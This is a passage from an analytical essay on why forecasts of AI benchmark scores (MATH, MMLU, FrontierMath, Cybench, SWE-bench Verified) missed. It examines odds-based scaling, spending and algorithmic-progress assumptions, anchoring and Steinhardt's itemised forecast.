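| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Hendrycks and colleagues were right about the limited effect of model size. Making PaLM more than 60 times larger added only 7.3 points. Mathematical training added 24.8 points to the largest model, and voting added another 16.7. The smallest model with mathematical training beat both the largest one without it and the Hypermind crowd's median of 12.7%. The table doesn't show the separate effect of writing out the steps, because the standard test prompts included solved problems.

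The jump was probably not due to memorised answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues changed the wording or the numbers in twenty problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved, and found no clear drop in accuracy.

The assumption that methods would stay the same was false, and it would lead forecasters to underestimate progress on both MATH and MMLU. On MMLU, DeepMind's Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.5 points with a quarter of the parameters. But it isn't clear that the Hypermind crowd made this assumption. If the crowd had expected only larger models, its median forecast for MATH should have been nearer the 8.8% that PaLM reached. The actual median of 12.7% suggests that it allowed for some new methods, though far too little. This is an inference from the median, not a reason the crowd gave.

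There is some written evidence from other groups. One LessWrong commenter expected no system to pass 90% on MATH by 2030 without tools, because that would take significant algorithmic improvements. By January 2025, the best score was 94.8%. When Steinhardt's research group released MATH, someone told the group that the dataset was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do.

The XPT is better evidence because it has figures from two groups. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with the assumptions in a model by Epoch AI. One assumption is the speed of algorithmic progress, meaning how much more researchers can get out of the same amount of computing each year. The superforecasters' range was 1.2 to 1.6 times a year, the experts' was 1.4 to 1.7 times and Epoch AI's was 1.6 to 4.5 times (all converted from powers of ten). Both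 groups therefore expected methods to improve slowly, but Epoch AI's range is also an estimate, so the comparison doesn't prove them wrong.

### Steps in points and steps in odds

Todd found another mistake in his own forecasts. He hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%.

The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Moving from 2% to 4% correct raises the odds from 2/98 to 4/96, or 2.04 times. Moving from 10% to 20% raises them from 10/90 to 20/80, or 2.25 times. The two steps therefore multiply the odds by almost the same amount, and the exact match for 2% to 4% would be 10% to 18.5%. Moving from 10% to 12% multiplies the odds by only 1.23.

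The log-odds are the logarithm of this ratio, so multiplying the odds by the same factor every year adds the same amount to the log-odds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models scores with the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. The log-odds of the score equal α × (C − D), so if capability grows steadily, the log-odds do too. According to the paper, real scores roughly follow an S-shaped curve over time. MMLU questions have four options, so the curve starts at 25%, the score for guessing, and the odds need adjusting.

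Suppose the odds on a test double every year, starting from a score of 2%.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.5% | 14.0% | 24.6% | 39.5% | 56.6% | 72.3% | 83.9% | 91.3% |
| Gain in points | – | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 17.1 | 15.7 | 11.6 | 7.3 |

In year 3, a forecaster who expects last year's gain to repeat would predict 20.5% for year 4, about four points too low. In year 7, the same forecaster would predict 88.0% for year 8, about four points too high. Assuming equal yearly gains therefore makes forecasts too low when scores are low and too high when scores are high, even though the underlying rate of progress has not changed.

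The Hypermind crowd didn't make the mistake of expecting the same gain in points each year on MATH. If it had, its median for 2025 would have been about 30%, but it was 52%. The odds implied by its medians rise by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 between consecutive dates, which is close to a straight line in log-odds. This shape was reasonable, but the crowd badly underestimated the slope, since Minerva raised the odds almost fourteenfold by the first date. No one who evaluated the contest made this calculation, which is an inference from the published medians alone.

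LEAP's experts look more like people who thought in percentage points. The odds implied by their FrontierMath medians (31% for 2025, 55% for 2027 and 75% for 2030) grow by a factor of about 1.65 a year until 2027 and 1.35 a year after that. The experts could have had a good reason to expect this slowdown, though. According to Epoch AI, about a quarter of the problems are at research level, so the experts may have thought that the last problems would be much harder.

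The AI Digest survey's errors also look different when measured in odds. The table gives the factor by which the odds rose from the starting score to the end of 2025, using the scores after o3's release.

| Test | Starting score | Factor in the median forecast | Actual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| Cybench | 35% | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 2.9 | 1.7 |

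The error on OSWorld was almost twice as large as the error on SWE-bench Verified when measured in points, but the two were about equal when measured in odds. Cybench was clearly the worst forecast in odds. The direction of the errors also fits the idea that forecasters assumed scores rise in even steps, since the two clear underestimates started at low scores and the overestimate started at a high one. But some respondents explained their SWE-bench forecasts by saying that scores rise quickly on the steep part of an S-shaped curve. They knew about the curve and still forecast too much progress, so an assumption of even steps can't explain their error.

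### Money, effort and what laboratories report

A forecast of the best benchmark score depends on how hard people will try to raise it. Both XPT groups expected spending on the largest training runs to grow slowly. The superforecasters' range was 6.4% to 11% a year and the experts' was 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch AI's was 34% to 91.4%. At 11% a year, spending takes nearly seven years to double, and at 34% it takes less than two and a half.

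The effects of higher spending and better algorithms multiply. If both grew at the top of the experts' ranges, the combined growth would be 2.0 times a year, still below the 2.2 times from the bottom of Epoch AI's ranges. This calculation is not from the comparison, and it ignores cheaper chips. Someone who expects so little growth in resources will probably forecast low scores on every test of language models. The experts expected somewhat more growth than the superforecasters and also forecast higher scores on all three XPT benchmarks, although two groups are too few to establish a link.

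The two groups may have agreed partly because of the tournament's discussions. Both the experts and the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence, which itself forecast that one would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025. A reader who checked the tournament's records found that the experts started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after the discussions, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. Another reader saw groupthink among superforecasters, though the experts changed their forecasts more on this question. If the experts were deferring to people with better records, the two groups' similar forecasts are closer to one opinion than to two independent ones.

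The Metaculus tournament is evidence against the general explanation that forecasters underestimated progress because they expected too little research effort. Its crowd expected more research than took place, but less progress than that research produced.

In Epoch AI's reading of AI Digest respondents' explanations for Cybench, many thought companies would have a reason not to report a high score on a hacking test, because it would bring scrutiny. Others gave little weight to the existing trend and said the test was hard. The assumption about reporting was false, since the best published score reached 82%, and it explains why Cybench had the worst forecast of the five.

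Epoch AI suspected that the same premise had a small effect on forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings. It can't have been the main cause of the low forecast for biological and chemical weapons, because companies would have the same reason to understate every risk, yet respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating and a 65% chance that it would raise its autonomy rating. OpenAI raised both. The worry about reporting also isn't a shared assumption, because it comes from a single group and there is no sign of it among superforecasters or researchers.

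### Steinhardt's itemised forecast

Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast is unusual because he wrote down how many percentage points he expected each possible improvement to add to the MATH score. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, he reviewed the list to check whether he had been right for the right reasons.

| Source of improvement | Forecast, July 2022 | His estimate of what happened by June 2023 |
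|---|---|---|
| Better ways to choose among sampled answers | 8 easily, up to 25 | About 10, but the rules excluded it |
| Further training on more mathematics | About 5 | −1, because the new system had less of it |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| A better balance of model size and training data | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if anyone built it | 5 |
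| More general training data | Not on the list | 2 |

He had evidence for most of these numbers. He based the first row on Minerva's results. The 62-billion-parameter model produced a correct, properly reasoned solution in at least one of its 256 attempts on at least 68% of the problems, but voting found the right answer on only 43.4%. A better way of choosing among the attempts could therefore gain up to 25 points. For the second row, he estimated how much mathematical text was on the internet and concluded that Minerva had already used most of it.

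He also estimated the chance that no relevant paper would appear in the next year. He counted six papers since the beginning of 2019 that had set broad records with a language model, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next year is e^−1.7, or 18%. For papers aimed at mathematics he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two kinds of paper were independent, the chance of seeing neither would be 6%. He thought they were probably correlated, and that some new models might not be tested on MATH at all, so he raised the estimate to 12%.

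Steinhardt's median forecast of 73% was close to the result of 69.6%, but some of the errors in his list of expected gains cancelled out. He had expected too much from voting and mathematical training, and too little from model size and general data. The largest gain that counted was the 8 points for better reasoning. He had expected it to come from better prompts, but it came mostly from training GPT-4 on its own correct solutions. The researchers who set the record did this only to standardise the format of its answers. Steinhardt guessed that it had also improved accuracy, because a similar technique had done so on another mathematics test.

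His estimates for 2023 are also guesses, because nobody outside OpenAI could remove one ingredient from GPT-4 and test the rest. They add up to 18 points, while the actual gain was 19.3. Even so, his list made his mistakes visible. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data and that a new system can be worse than its predecessor in some respects. He could add both to his next forecast, which would have been hard if he had published only a median.

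On MMLU he had expected general increases in scale to matter most, and they did. He had also expected better step-by-step prompts to help, but GPT-4 set the record without them. People had already used such prompts on other tests, but nobody had published a qualifying MMLU result with them.

### Back to the older trend

Steinhardt also openly stated his assumption that progress on MATH would continue at 60% of its earlier pace. The record rose by 1.6 points a month over the following year, about 55% of the earlier 2.9. His choice of scale made little difference. Continuing the earlier pace gave him 85.1% in points and would have given about 88% in odds, which is further from the result. It mattered more whether he treated Minerva's jump as a lasting pace or a single event.

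He assumed that the record score on MMLU would rise at 75% of its earlier pace, but the pace increased from about 1.2 points a month to about 1.6.

Todd made a similar assumption in early 2025. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and it was unclear whether it would stay on the faster trend or return to its earlier speed. He often put his forecasts about halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. He thinks this was a big reason his early forecasts were too slow, and says his forecasts were more accurate after he corrected it at the end of 2025. LEAP's experts may have done the same on FrontierMath, as their forecasts also show progress slowing after 2025, but this is a guess based on their median forecasts.

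The AI Digest respondents who forecast FrontierMath after o3's jump made the opposite mistake and predicted scores that were too high. In Epoch AI's evaluation, the writer admits the same error, having expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025 and thought 75% a reasonable forecast. The writer had assumed that models would soon solve most of the graduate-level problems. But a problem's difficulty for people poorly predicted whether models could solve it, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

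The groups did not share an assumption about what happens after a jump in benchmark scores. Steinhardt and Todd expected a slowdown, and Steinhardt was right on one test and wrong on the other. The AI Digest respondents overestimated progress after o3. Some LEAP panelists may have expected a return to the older trend, which would plausibly explain their forecasts.

### Other explanations

A general habit of expecting little change doesn't fit the XPT's climate forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute found to be too fast.

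Anchoring, or staying too close to a number one has just seen, is harder to rule out because most organisers show forecasters the current record. It probably explains part of the Hypermind result, and it fits the Metaculus forecasts that drifted towards the existing record. It doesn't fit the SWE-bench Verified forecasts. The AI Digest survey's organisers updated the starting scores several weeks after it opened, and some respondents reasoned from the old score of 55.0% instead of 71.7%. Reasoning from the lower score should have lowered the median forecast, but it was still seven points too high.

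Some respondents paid too little attention to the information they were given. The survey listed a theoretical maximum score for each of the seven RE-Bench problems. These maximums average about 1.82, but a few people forecast scores above that.

Bad luck could have caused any single miss, or several at once if one advance affected many tests. The best argument against luck in 2021 is that scores on new tests had jumped suddenly before. A reader of Steinhardt's first evaluation pointed out that the record on Lambada, a language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication, almost exactly as happened on MATH. The reader thought forecasters should have given a score as high as 80% more than a 5% chance, because MATH was new and few people had tried it, but admitted to saying so with hindsight. On this view, the crowd's median may have been wrong through bad luck,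 but its narrow distribution was a mistake that forecasters could have avoided by looking at earlier tests.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Assuming that methods would stay the same, or expecting too little spending, can only explain forecasts that were too slow. Neither explains the forecasts for adversarial CIFAR-10, laundry-folding robots and SWE-bench Verified, which were too fast. Assuming that scores rise in even steps could explain the forecasts that were too fast on tests with high scores, but not the one for adversarial CIFAR-10, where the error was small and may need no explanation.

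Wrong expectations about effort could produce errors in both directions. Forecasts would be too slow on tests that attract more work than expected, as MATH did when Google built a model for mathematics, and too fast on tests that laboratories ignore, as they may have done with Angry Birds. This explanation covers more cases than any of the others, but it is also the easiest to abuse, because after any surprise one can say that people must have tried harder than expected. Testing it would require a measure of effort that doesn't depend on the score, such as Steinhardt's count of record-setting papers. No one seems to have collected such a measure for the tests on which forecasts were too fast.

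SWE-bench Verified doesn't fit even this explanation. Respondents expected its score to rise quickly because laboratories were working hard on it. They noted that Anthropic often put the test first when it announced a new model, and that some people's job was to raise scores on it. They also thought that its coding tasks suited the new reasoning models. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the score didn't end up closer to 90%. Between them, the many different models in Epoch AI's own runs had solved 87% of the problems, which is less than the median forecast of 88%.
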